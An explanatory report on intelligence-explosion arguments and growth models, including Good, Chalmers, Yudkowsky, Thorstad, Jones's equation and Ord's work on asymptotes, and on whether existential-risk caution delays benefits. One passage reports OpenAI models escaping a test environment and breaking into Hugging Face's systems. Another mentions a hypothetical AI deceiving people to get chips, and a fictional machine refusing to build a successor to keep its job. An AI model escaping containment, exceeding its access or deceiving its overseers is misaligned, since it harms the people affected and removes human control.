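# Would limited intelligence delay an intelligence explosion, and could fear of existential risk prolong scarcity?

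## What an intelligence explosion and scarcity mean here

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems speed up AI research, the better systems that result speed it up again, and advances that would have taken years take months or less. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in 1965. For most of the time since then it was a thought experiment, but AI systems now do a large part of the work of building new AI systems, and companies and governments have begun to plan for a possible explosion. This raises two questions. Would limits on intelligence, in people or in machines, hold such an explosion back? And could fear that advanced AI might destroy humanity slow a technology that would have helped people, keeping them poor, sick and short-lived for longer than necessary?

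The two answers depend on each other because weighing the harm from delay against the benefits of caution requires some view of how fast AI could advance. If progress with AI continues at the familiar rate, a one-year pause leaves people one year of ordinary progress behind where they would have been. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very fast technological change would bring, considers a world in which AI drives a century of progress in a decade. A one-year pause before that decade would leave people roughly ten years of ordinary progress behind for most of it. Delay therefore does more harm the sooner and larger AI's benefits would be, which depends partly on whether an explosion is possible. But the possibility of an explosion also strengthens the case for caution. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter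 and colleagues, 2026) argues that a sudden rise in capability would leave society less time to steer away from dangers or adapt to them.

### Terms

It took four years to get from GPT-2, a language model that wrote grammatical nonsense, to GPT-4, which could answer hard questions about law and science. In an intelligence explosion, as Chan and colleagues use the term, a step of that size might take about six months. They admit that there is still no precise test for it.

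*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stricter definition, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Certain equations have this property, but Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects it to happen literally, since something would stop the real process first. The looser definition is the useful one for questions about medicine and living standards.

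It is not always clear what counts as an intelligence explosion. Ord describes a case in which AI speeds up research tenfold and no more. A year's progress would take about five weeks, but the speedup would not cause further speedups. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also distinguishes rapid progress from progress that amplifies itself, and adds that progress can start to amplify itself before anyone sees it speed up. Cunningham and colleagues call self-amplifying progress "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that it keeps getting faster even if the supply of human researchers, chips and other outside inputs stops growing. Fully automating research would not guarantee this, because the remaining problems might get harder faster than the automated researchers get better.

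A related phrase, "recursive self-improvement", causes a lot of confusion because people who agree on every fact can define it differently and so disagree about whether it has begun. Ord applies it to everything from AI that helps a little with research to AI that does all of it. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses it only for a system that designs its own successor with no human help.

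AI R&D is the research and engineering that produce new AI systems. Anthropic divides it into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, monitoring training runs) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting results, deciding what to try next). Finding out why a training run keeps crashing is a typical task.

Compute is the computing hardware that developers use to train models, run the finished models, and test research ideas on a smaller scale before committing to them. A company can have plenty of compute for one of these uses and too little for another.

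A software intelligence explosion is an intelligence explosion driven by better algorithms, data and code while computing hardware stays fixed. A phone that runs faster after an update, with no new parts, has improved in the same way. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, counts nearly everything except the chips as software, including the design of the neural network, the training method, the choice of data, and the extra code that lets a model use a web browser or work with copies of itself. Some software improvements let developers get the same performance from less compute, and others let a model do things no model could do before.

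In this loop, better software lets a developer run more AI researchers, or smarter ones, on the same chips, and those researchers find further improvements to the software. Chan and colleagues focus on this version because a developer can use an improved model almost immediately, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. Earlier technologies also had feedback loops (better chips run better chip-design tools), but people still did most of the work. The difference would be that AI takes over a growing share of it. Hardware would also improve, so assuming it stays fixed probably makes an intelligence explosion harder to achieve than it would be in reality.

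Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered disease that left no survivors would be an existential catastrophe, but a flood that destroyed a city would not, because the rest of the world could recover. The main worry with AI is that people will lose control of systems more capable than themselves. The exact definition is still disputed. The philosopher Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, examines whether it should refer to lost potential or to lost expected value, and whose probabilities should count. If it refers to lost potential, a ban on advanced AI that was never lifted might itself be an existential catastrophe.

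Scarcity here means a lack of goods that people need or want and that better technology could supply, including health and years of life. For example, some patients are waiting for donor kidneys, which laboratories might one day grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions much longer healthy lives and enough material abundance for everyone to live better than today's billionaires. The definition excludes some things people lack, such as old friends, because, as Anthropic remarks, no amount of intelligence can turn a stranger into one over a weekend.

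### Three meanings of "limited intelligence"

The claim that limited intelligence would delay an intelligence explosion can mean at least three things, and evidence about one is often irrelevant to the others.

Limited intelligence can mean that human researchers are too few or too slow to start an intelligence explosion. People have to build the first AI system that is good at AI research, and few can. The leading companies together employ thousands of researchers, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the growth of research effort worldwide at under 5% a year. This shortage would delay the start of an explosion without weakening the explosion itself. It might even make the eventual jump larger, since automated researchers add most where human ones are scarcest.

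Limited intelligence can also mean that early AI systems are too weak at research to keep the process going. Ord allows that the process could stall because of limitations in the starting AI, well before any deeper limit applies. The weakness people mention most is poor judgement about which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an idea. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), humans were still choosing the research goals in August 2026. Anthropic's essay leaves open whether poor judgement is a temporary weakness, like AI's former inability to explain jokes, or whether fixing it will require a new idea about how to build models.

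An intelligence explosion that stalls early is different from one that stops at a high level of intelligence. Ord lists several limits that an explosion might reach after it starts, including the best that neural networks can do, the best that silicon chips can do, and the information missing from the available training data. Even a perfect reasoner would still have to run experiments to learn about the world. Any of these would eventually limit AI's intelligence, but none would have delayed the explosion.

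Finally, the claim can mean that something other than intelligence is in short supply. A restaurant with one oven gains little from a tenth cook. Similarly, if progress in AI depends on compute for experiments, a million AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting for chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) treats this as a question of how easily research labour can substitute for research compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* explains that if the two are poor substitutes and compute is fixed, adding researchers pushes the pace of progress towards a ceiling but never past it. There would still be room for an explosion if that ceiling allowed progress to become a hundred times faster, but not if it only allowed the pace to double.

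Chan and colleagues name four frictions that work against an intelligence explosion, and they fit these meanings fairly well. Tasks that resist automation reflect a weakness of the AI. Limits on compute and data are external bottlenecks, as are steps that take time, such as a large training run, which can last three months or more. Diminishing returns are harder to classify. Discoveries tend to get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, which is a fact about the problems, and the AI is too weak only if its abilities grow more slowly than the difficulty does.

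The last of the three meanings also applies outside the laboratory, so an intelligence explosion could happen while the kidney patient is still waiting. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that mathematics and computer science will speed up far more than drug development, where experiments are slow and expensive. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might improve quickly at the narrow skills of AI research without improving at the broad range of work the economy pays for.

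### From fear to scarcity

Fear of existential risk can prolong scarcity only through three steps, any of which can fail. The fear has to lead to rules or voluntary restraint, these have to slow AI down, and the slowdown has to delay goods that would otherwise have arrived.

Fear sometimes produces restraint. After OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused parts of its development of new models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) called behaviour of this kind a warning shot. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, has gone much further, proposing to delay superintelligence until 2040, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

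But fear often leads to no action, or only to preparation. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes a statement whose signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fear of a rival can also outweigh fear of AI. That September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "we can't pause" because China would not.

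Even where rules exist, they may not work. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists ways a pause could go wrong: the work could move to less scrupulous developers or into military programmes, companies could comply on paper without reducing the real danger, or chips and algorithms could keep improving so that AI leaps ahead once the pause ends. Anthropic points out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Software progress makes the problem worse because many proposed rules rely on counting chips, and a software intelligence explosion would not need more chips.

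Nolan reports that in mid-2026 US restrictions took two Anthropic models out of use for several weeks and delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Customers had to wait, but a company that keeps using a model internally can continue doing AI research with it, so a delayed release doesn't necessarily slow progress at the frontier.

Slower AI progress may not delay the goods that AI could help produce. If a treatment has to go through a ten-year trial, an AI that arrives two years late may not change when patients get it. Anthropic expects bottlenecks like this to set the pace of change for most people, however fast the laboratories go. Where a cure does depend on better AI, delay does serious harm, and Bostrom's argument against long delays starts from the 170,000 people who die every day. He also warns that a short pause could become a permanent ban, in which case the goods would never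 arrive.

A catastrophe would end the benefits too. Suppose, for illustration, that the fast route had a one-in-four chance of killing everyone. Then, in expectation, a quarter of the cures it seemed to promise would never arrive, so it would be wrong to blame caution for their loss. But as far as this risk is concerned, waiting is justified only if the danger shrinks in the meantime.

### Kinds of evidence

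No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Philosophical arguments identify what would have to be true for a machine to use its intelligence to keep becoming more intelligent, but not when this would happen or how large the effect would be. Growth models, which economists first built to explain how research raises living standards, turn those conditions into equations. They can show what follows from an assumption about diminishing returns, but not whether the assumption is right.

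Some researchers try to estimate the missing numbers statistically from past AI progress. Whitfill and Wu, for example, assembled data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. But compute grew quickly throughout the period for which such records exist, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from better ideas rather than more compute. Experiments on AI systems and companies' internal records give more direct evidence of the process, but the companies hold much of this information and mostly decide for themselves what to publish.

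Ethical and economic models of delay estimate how long a society should wait, given the danger, the benefits and the speed at which safety improves. Nobody has measured those inputs well, and the answer also depends on whether we count the interests of only people now alive or everyone who might ever live. The history of caution about nuclear power, crops and medicines provides real evidence that restraint sometimes led to deaths and sometimes prevented them, but none of those technologies did the research for its own next version.

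## Philosophical arguments about self-improving intelligence

### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made the case for an intelligence explosion in three sentences. Written out as numbered steps, including one that he left unstated, it goes like this:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person.
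2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. A gain in intelligence brings at least a comparable gain in the ability to raise intelligence.
5. So each machine designs a better one, the gains do not die away, and machines leave human intelligence far behind.

The whole argument depends on step 4, the only unstated step. I. J. Good did not name it, so this report calls it "the feedback premise." Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the first machine, but steps 1 to 3 guarantee only one round of improvement. Each later round might bring a smaller gain than the one before.

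Good also guessed that the step from human-level machines to ultraintelligent ones would be short. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, since the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good answered that for twice the price one could probably have an ultraintelligent machine, but he gave no grounds for the figure. The paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but a few pages later Good allows that its value to the world might be negative.

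### Restating the feedback premise

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers called the feedback premise the proportionality thesis. It holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. For instance, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can design one 10% more intelligent than itself. At that rate, intelligence would grow a hundredfold in 49 generations. Chalmers also described how the thesis could fail. A 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain, then to 2.5%, and so on, in which case intelligence would level off at about 21% above the original designer's, no matter how many generations followed.

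The thesis only has to hold for one kind of machine, and only until that kind reaches superintelligence, which Chalmers puts as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Programming ability could replace a general notion of intelligence in the argument, if programs that are good at programming can write programs that are better at it. But then the rest of the world would benefit only if programming ability goes along with something people care about, such as skill at medical research. Chalmers considers how closely such abilities are linked an open question.

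The premise matters more than it may seem. In a second paper called *The Singularity* (2012), a reply to his commentators, Chalmers repeats a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The likely flaw is that a teacher who is 10% better than her colleagues doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching than theirs. Anyone who believes in an intelligence explosion has to explain why designing AI is different in this respect.

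In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks about "returns on cognitive reinvestment". These are the extra intelligence a system gains when it uses its intelligence to get better algorithms and more or faster computers. He illustrates this with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to k = 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. With k below 1, the reaction would have died out.

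The Chicago reaction was slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, from the further breakdown of fission products. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same k, the doubling would have taken a tenth of a second. So once k is high enough for the process to grow, whether anyone has time to respond depends on the generation time (how long each round takes). Yudkowsky uses k to sort opinions into an "intelligence fizzle" (k below 1), an "intelligence combustion" (slightly above 1) and an "intelligence explosion" (well above 1, with short generations), without claiming that AI must behave like uranium.

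Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has the most compact version:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Bostrom's formula separates the designers' ability from the difficulty of the problem, while the proportionality thesis combines them. If optimisation power rises in proportion to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom also considered a case in which recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad writes that intelligence in that model grows a thousandfold in under 18 months.

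Yudkowsky argues that Good's definition requires more intelligence than is needed to start an intelligence explosion, because a machine that is excellent at computer science could start one even if it were very bad at charming people. He suggests an upper limit of an AI equivalent to the mathematician John von Neumann, running fast and in many copies, because if that couldn't build something better than itself, people couldn't either. He also accepts that AI might contribute almost nothing until it can do computer science about as well as people, much as mice would do no better than chance at redesigning mice. In that case, human researchers would have to bring AI up to that level themselves.

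Those able to build more intelligent machines may also choose not to. Good mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. Good replies that the machine could gradually upgrade itself instead. Chalmers, however, thinks the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion is that people or machines will choose not to have one. But when he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the US government would not prevent an explosion, because a foreign power might then create one first.

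### Harder discoveries, luck and cost

Alexander Kruel's online essay *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, from around 2011, compares intelligence to a searchlight that picks out things nobody knew to look for. A brighter light reaches further, but the next discovery may also lie further away than the last. An intelligence explosion would require the light's reach to grow faster than the gaps between discoveries, and Kruel sees no reason to assume that it would.

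Thorstad makes a similar point by comparing research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish get caught first. Even a more intelligent researcher would be left with the harder problems. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to over forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one.

The best reply is to accept all this and ask whether the researchers improve faster than the problems get harder. Yudkowsky points out that human engineers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip while their brains stayed roughly the same, and that if they had been running on the chips themselves, each doubling would have sped them up. Thorstad counts chips as evidence for his own side, because keeping up the pace took a huge increase in research effort. Both can be right, since the effort did have to grow, but in an intelligence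 explosion AI would supply the growth. Yudkowsky adds that it would be a strange coincidence if chips became much harder to improve just as AI began improving them.

Kruel's second worry is that intelligence, like evolution, relies on luck to find something truly new. He grants that intelligence has an advantage over evolution because it can plan ahead and run experiments directly. But he thinks even Einstein was fortunate to be born when physics was ready for his ideas. The noisiness of the human brain might help people find new ideas by distracting them from the obvious path.

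This seems to me the weakest of his objections, since luck improves with the number of attempts.

A commenter on the essay observed that innovations are more frequent when there are more scientists, with more time and closer contact with one another. Software can increase all three. If discovery depends on chance, a developer who runs a million copies of an AI researcher gets a million chances. The objection still has some force where each attempt requires an experiment on scarce chips.

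Kruel also suspects that self-improvement may not be worthwhile. If the next gain in intelligence takes more computation and time than it is worth, a rational machine would do better to pursue its goals with the intelligence it has, or to acquire better sensors. Another commenter supported him by arguing that only a few tens of species have evolved much intelligence, so it can't usually be worth the resources it requires.

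But an animal has to feed its brain every day of its life, whereas a developer can pay for a better design once and copy it indefinitely. The return also depends on what the intelligence is used for. One reply under the essay gave the example of a program that needs a kilowatt of computing to save 5% of the energy, which is useless in a robot vacuum cleaner but well worth having in a power station. So Kruel has identified a real condition, but whether AI research meets it is more a question of costs and returns than of philosophy.

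### What events have overtaken

Some of Kruel's premises about the state of AI are now out of date. He asked why no learning algorithm had taught itself chess from the rules alone, and DeepMind's AlphaZero did so in 2017 by playing against itself. This wasn't an intelligence explosion, though. AlphaZero could learn from the result of each game, which is a perfect measure of success, and it got better at chess without getting any better at designing chess programs.

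He also expected progress to come from painstaking work on expert systems, each good at one narrow task, and doubted that anyone could combine them efficiently into a general intelligence. Developers avoided this problem by training single language models that can write code, translate and answer questions about law. He asked, too, whether intelligence could be applied to itself. AI already does some AI research, which shows that this is possible but not how large the returns are.

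Kruel's argument about resources also needs revising, because companies give AI systems chips and ask them to help with the research. He pictured an AI that had to deceive people to get chips, but needed those chips to become clever enough to deceive them. He was right that new hardware depends on factories and the wider economy, but a software intelligence explosion would not have to wait for new hardware.

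His searchlight argument has not dated in the same way, because no single achievement can show how far apart the next discoveries lie.

### Computational complexity

The most technical objection comes from the discussion under Kruel's essay. Computer scientists distinguish problems that a computer can solve quickly (the class P) from problems whose solutions it can check quickly (the class NP). Most believe that some NP problems can't be solved quickly. An example is the travelling salesman problem, which involves finding the shortest route through a list of cities. With 20 cities, there are about 60 quadrillion possible routes.

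A commenter pointed out that designing circuit boards involves a version of this problem, and that managing a computer's memory involves graph colouring, another hard problem. If P and NP differ strongly enough, an AI trying to improve its own hardware and software might soon need vastly more computation for each further gain.

Others replied that a system could improve itself by solving the many easier problems instead, and that hardware and software had already improved a great deal. The first commenter partly agreed, noting that complexity theory describes how difficulty grows in the worst case, and that the cases engineers meet may be much easier. But some algorithms have little room for improvement. For example, the best known method for finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is provably close to the best possible. The commenter concluded that complexity was no "slamdunk"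 against runaway self-improvement and that the question needed research.

Self-improvement does not seem to require optimal solutions. A delivery company can shorten its route without finding the shortest possible one, and chip designers have made decades of progress without perfect layouts. To rule out an explosion on the basis of complexity theory, one would have to show that good-enough solutions also become too hard to compute, and that this happens soon after AI passes the human level.

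Selmer Bringsjord raised a related objection, arguing that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a higher computational class and so can never produce superintelligence. Chalmers replied that a single class may contain mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein, so it could also contain something cleverer than Einstein.

### Bottlenecks, physics and measuring intelligence

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth is unchanged, the whole process runs only ten times faster. But a tenfold speedup would still be enormous, and researchers also work on whatever is slowing them down. Yudkowsky remarks that an intelligent agent will look for a way around an obstacle, unlike a pile of uranium bricks, which will not push out the rod that is damping its reaction. How often the agent would succeed depends on the obstacle.

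Thorstad argues from physics that growth eventually runs into limits on energy, money and matter. Some transistors are already only about ten atoms wide. Nobody in the debate denies that there are limits, but they may be far off. Signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and Yudkowsky calculates that thinking could in principle be a million times faster than it is in people. A mind at that speed would do a year of human thinking, though not a year of experiments, in 31 seconds.

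Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows as fast as hardware capacity. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

This is strong evidence against inferring intelligence from transistor counts. It is weaker evidence about self-improvement, for two reasons. First, hardware is only one input. Yudkowsky notes that the chess program Deep Rybka 3 had a rating about 500 points above that of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, on about a fifth of the computing speed. Second, whether progress looks linear depends on the scale. On the Elo scale used in chess, each equal step up multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by the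 same factor, so the same progress looks linear in rating points and exponential in odds.

Chalmers admits that this problem affects his own argument. "A comparable gain" has no definite meaning without an agreed unit of intelligence, so if the proportionality thesis is true on one measure, it will almost certainly be false on another, such as the logarithm of the first.

### The burden of proof

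Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders have not produced strong enough evidence for it, though he does not claim that one is impossible. Fast growth often stops. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 projected that it would reach infinity by 2026. The United Nations has since projected that it will level off at around 11 billion.

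Thorstad is most persuasive when he responds to the evidence that defenders of the proportionality thesis do offer. Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person, suggesting that a fairly small difference in ability determined whether someone designed a computer or nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was yet unable to design a computer, and the machines Turing designed could not design anything.

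Bostrom's case for falling recalcitrance is no stronger. Thorstad is right that improvement was getting harder, since the effort behind better chips grew many times over. Bostrom supposed that computing capacity had been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which would mean that improvement was getting easier. Correcting this removes his main historical reason for expecting growth faster than exponential. It doesn't show that AI research must stall, since an AI workforce could grow in numbers as well as in ability.

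The burden of proof also depends on how much growth is claimed. Thorstad argues against the claim that growth will continue until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. He accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. That could allow for a burst that compressed four years of AI progress into six months and then ended, which would still matter a great deal to anyone waiting for a medical treatment or worried about losing control of AI.

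Kruel argues that if intelligence explosions were common in the universe, some of the resulting machines should have spread far enough for astronomers to notice, but astronomers have seen no sign of them. In a commenter's example, someone starts out 20% confident that intelligent life is common and visible, 70% confident that it is rare, and splits the last 10% between civilisations that hide and civilisations that destroy themselves. Seeing no sign of life rules out the first possibility and raises their confidence that intelligent life is rare to 87.5%. The lack of sightings therefore mostly suggests that few civilisations get as far as building AI, and is weak evidence about what happens when one does.

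A low probability of an explosion might not settle how to respond to it. Kruel doubted that the chance was clearly above 1%, but Chalmers thinks that even a 1% chance within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it. Doubts about an explosion weaken hopes as well as fears, since some enthusiasts, as Thorstad notes, expected it to end ageing, disease and poverty.

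### Why the rest depends on rates

Argument alone can show that Good's conclusion does not follow without the feedback premise, and that the usual appeals to luck, complexity and physical limits do not refute it. But it cannot show how quickly, if at all, the gains shrink, because nothing in the concept of intelligence favours one rate over another. Small differences in that rate have large effects. If the first gain is again 10% and each later gain is half the size of the last, the total gain is 21%. If each is nine-tenths the size of the last, intelligence ends up at about 2.7 times its starting level. If the gains do not shrink, intelligence keeps rising until some outside limit stops it.

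The same goes for generation time. Forty-nine generations would take less than a year at one week each, but more than 24 years at six months each, which is long enough for laws, elections and a good deal of medical research.

Nobody can measure "10% more intelligent", so researchers use stand-ins, such as how much less compute a new algorithm needs to reach the same result and how much research went into finding it. In 2013, Yudkowsky asked both sides to write their views as growth curves and to say which historical records would prove them wrong.

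## Growth models of self-improving AI

Today, most of the growth curves Yudkowsky asked for start from an equation the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Jones wanted to explain why rich countries had hired many more researchers without growing any faster. The same equation, with AI systems in place of the researchers, gives a condition for progress to keep accelerating.

### Jones's equation

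dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each of them is.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect λ to be below 1 because researchers in a crowded field repeat each other's work and wait for each other's results. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers.

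The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which was Kruel's worry about the searchlight. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

growth rate = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate. Steady growth therefore requires an ever-larger research workforce. In the long run, technology grows λ/β times as fast as that workforce. For example, if λ/β is 0.5 and the workforce grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 2% a year. If the workforce stops growing, the growth rate of technology gradually falls toward zero.

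In Jones's model, the supply of human minds limits the pace of progress. Technology can increase that supply, but only indirectly. As Ord recounts, the economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the last million years human population had grown at a rate roughly proportional to its size. More people had more ideas, which improved technology, which supported more people. But raising a person takes about twenty years, much longer than starting another copy of a program.

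### Putting AI in place of the researchers

Suppose AI systems can do all of AI research as well as people can. Let C be the compute that a developer uses to run them, and let A now be their efficiency, meaning how much research they do per unit of that compute. The research workforce is then

L = C × A

If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this into the growth rate gives

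growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

With C fixed, doubling efficiency now has two effects. It doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and it uses up easy ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the first effect is a gain of 52% and the second cancels most of it, so each doubling raises the growth rate by 15%.

Progress therefore accelerates whenever λ is greater than β. Researchers usually write this as a condition on the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort, which is how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of research more than doubles the workforce, so the next doubling comes sooner. If r is 1, growth continues at a constant rate, and if r is below 1, growth slows. Good's feedback premise thus becomes a claim about the value of r, which researchers could try to measure.

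Ord also uses the letter r, but for the exponent on A in the equation for dA/dt, which is 1 + λ − β, rather than for the returns to research effort. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the returns to research effort are 1.5, while Ord's r is 1.2. Both pass 1 at the same point, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates, but they can't be swapped in a calculation.

### A worked example

Efficiency has no natural unit, so we can choose a scale that makes the arithmetic easier. Let B = A^β. On this scale β is 1, and every 1% rise in B changes the growth rate by (r − 1)%. If the growth rate starts at g0, then after t years it is

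g(t) = g0 / (1 − (r − 1) × g0 × t)

If r = 1.3 and g0 = 2 a year, B starts out doubling about every four months. The growth rate rises to 5 after one year and to 20, ten times its starting value, after a year and a half. Starting from estimates of past returns, Chan and colleagues also get about a year and a half for a tenfold rise.

Most of the acceleration comes late. The first year brings only about eighteen months' worth of progress at the original pace. Once the growth rate has risen tenfold, it takes eight weeks to rise tenfold again. At 20 months the denominator reaches zero and the growth rate becomes infinite. Each doubling takes about 81% as long as the one before (3.8 months, then 3, then 2.5), so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 months.

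If r = 0.8 and g0 = 1, the growth rate halves in the first five years, though B still rises 32-fold over that time.

An r below 1 does not rule out a dramatic burst of progress, because the formula only describes what happens after AI has taken over the research, and the switch to AI researchers could itself multiply the workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate the size of that workforce by dividing the roughly 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) that OpenAI can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 that a model uses to do a day's worth of human research. The result is equivalent to about 20 million human researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems.

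Suppose, much more cautiously, that automation multiplies the workforce by a thousand and that λ is 0.5. The pace of progress then jumps about 32-fold. If the growth rate was 1 a year before automation and r is 0.8, the first year afterward brings as much progress as ten years at the old pace, and the growth rate takes almost five years to fall back to its old level. That would count as an intelligence explosion on the looser definition, but not as what Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

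### Why growth need not become infinite

Some ceiling would presumably stop B long before it became infinite. Ord also shows a problem with the mathematics, because faster-than-exponential growth doesn't have to lead to a vertical asymptote, a date at which the curve goes straight up.

In the standard model, the speed of progress, dA/dt, is proportional to A raised to some power. Any power above 1, even 1.001, makes A infinite by a definite date. But if dA/dt equals A × log(A) instead, A outgrows every exponential curve and is still finite at every date.

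If f(A) is the speed of progress at level A, the time A takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity. This time is finite for A^1.001 and infinite for A × log(A). Ord suggests that the second equation could arise if each AI researcher's productivity were proportional to the logarithm of the total number of researchers, because they benefit a little from each other's work. He concedes that only a narrow range of equations behaves like this, and that duplicated effort or ideas becoming harder to find could easily push the real process outside that range.

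His more important point is that real feedback happens in rounds, whereas the standard model assumes that every improvement immediately helps to find the next one. When a microphone stands thirty metres from its loudspeaker, the howl builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. In AI research, someone has to find an improvement, build it into a new model, and put that model to work. If every round takes the same time, only a finite number can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total gain by that date is also finite, however quickly the gains grow.

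If each training run takes a fixed three months, the AI researchers improve only once every three months, when a new model replaces them. In this example, r is still 1.3, g0 is still 2, and the level of technology, B, starts at 1.

| Months | Continuous improvement | New model every three months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 12 | 21 | 6.8 |
| 18 | 2,150 | 26 |
| 24 | past the asymptote | 168 |
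| 30 | past the asymptote | 2,430 |

The asymptote disappears, and the research pace takes about 30 months instead of 18 to rise tenfold. Growth is still faster than exponential, since the first new model is 50% better than its predecessor and the tenth is more than four times better.

An asymptote becomes possible again only if the generation time falls towards zero quickly enough. If each training run took 10% less time than the last, an unlimited number of them would fit into 30 months, but not if the runs stopped getting shorter at one week. Ord proves that an asymptote occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one.

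If the rounds take a year, half a year, a third, a quarter, and so on, their total grows without limit, so there is no asymptote even if each round multiplies ability by an astronomical factor. If the times shrink very slightly faster than that, small, dwindling gains are enough to produce one. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an extreme case in 1985. If AI researchers took two years to double the speed of the computers they ran on, the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on, and computing speed would become infinite after four years.

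Generation times probably can't fall that far. Ord notes that some loops take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the extra code through which it uses its tools, but the gains soon run out if the model itself stays the same. Better training methods take months to pay off, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines might take decades. He therefore expects growth during an explosion to speed up while AI shortens each generation, settle into a very fast exponential once generations can't get any shorter, and level off as ability nears some ceiling.

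This also makes an explosion hard to recognise while it is happening. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the pattern could continue forever without reaching an asymptote, though many people would take it for a curve heading to infinity. Whether there is an asymptote depends on the whole future of the process, not on a few months of it. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times. That seems sensible to me, since the length of a training run is much easier to measure than intelligence.

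Some measures can go to infinity without anything strange happening. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes becomes infinite when it stops making them, which might mean only that it has mastered a narrow set of tasks.

### Feedback through hardware and the economy

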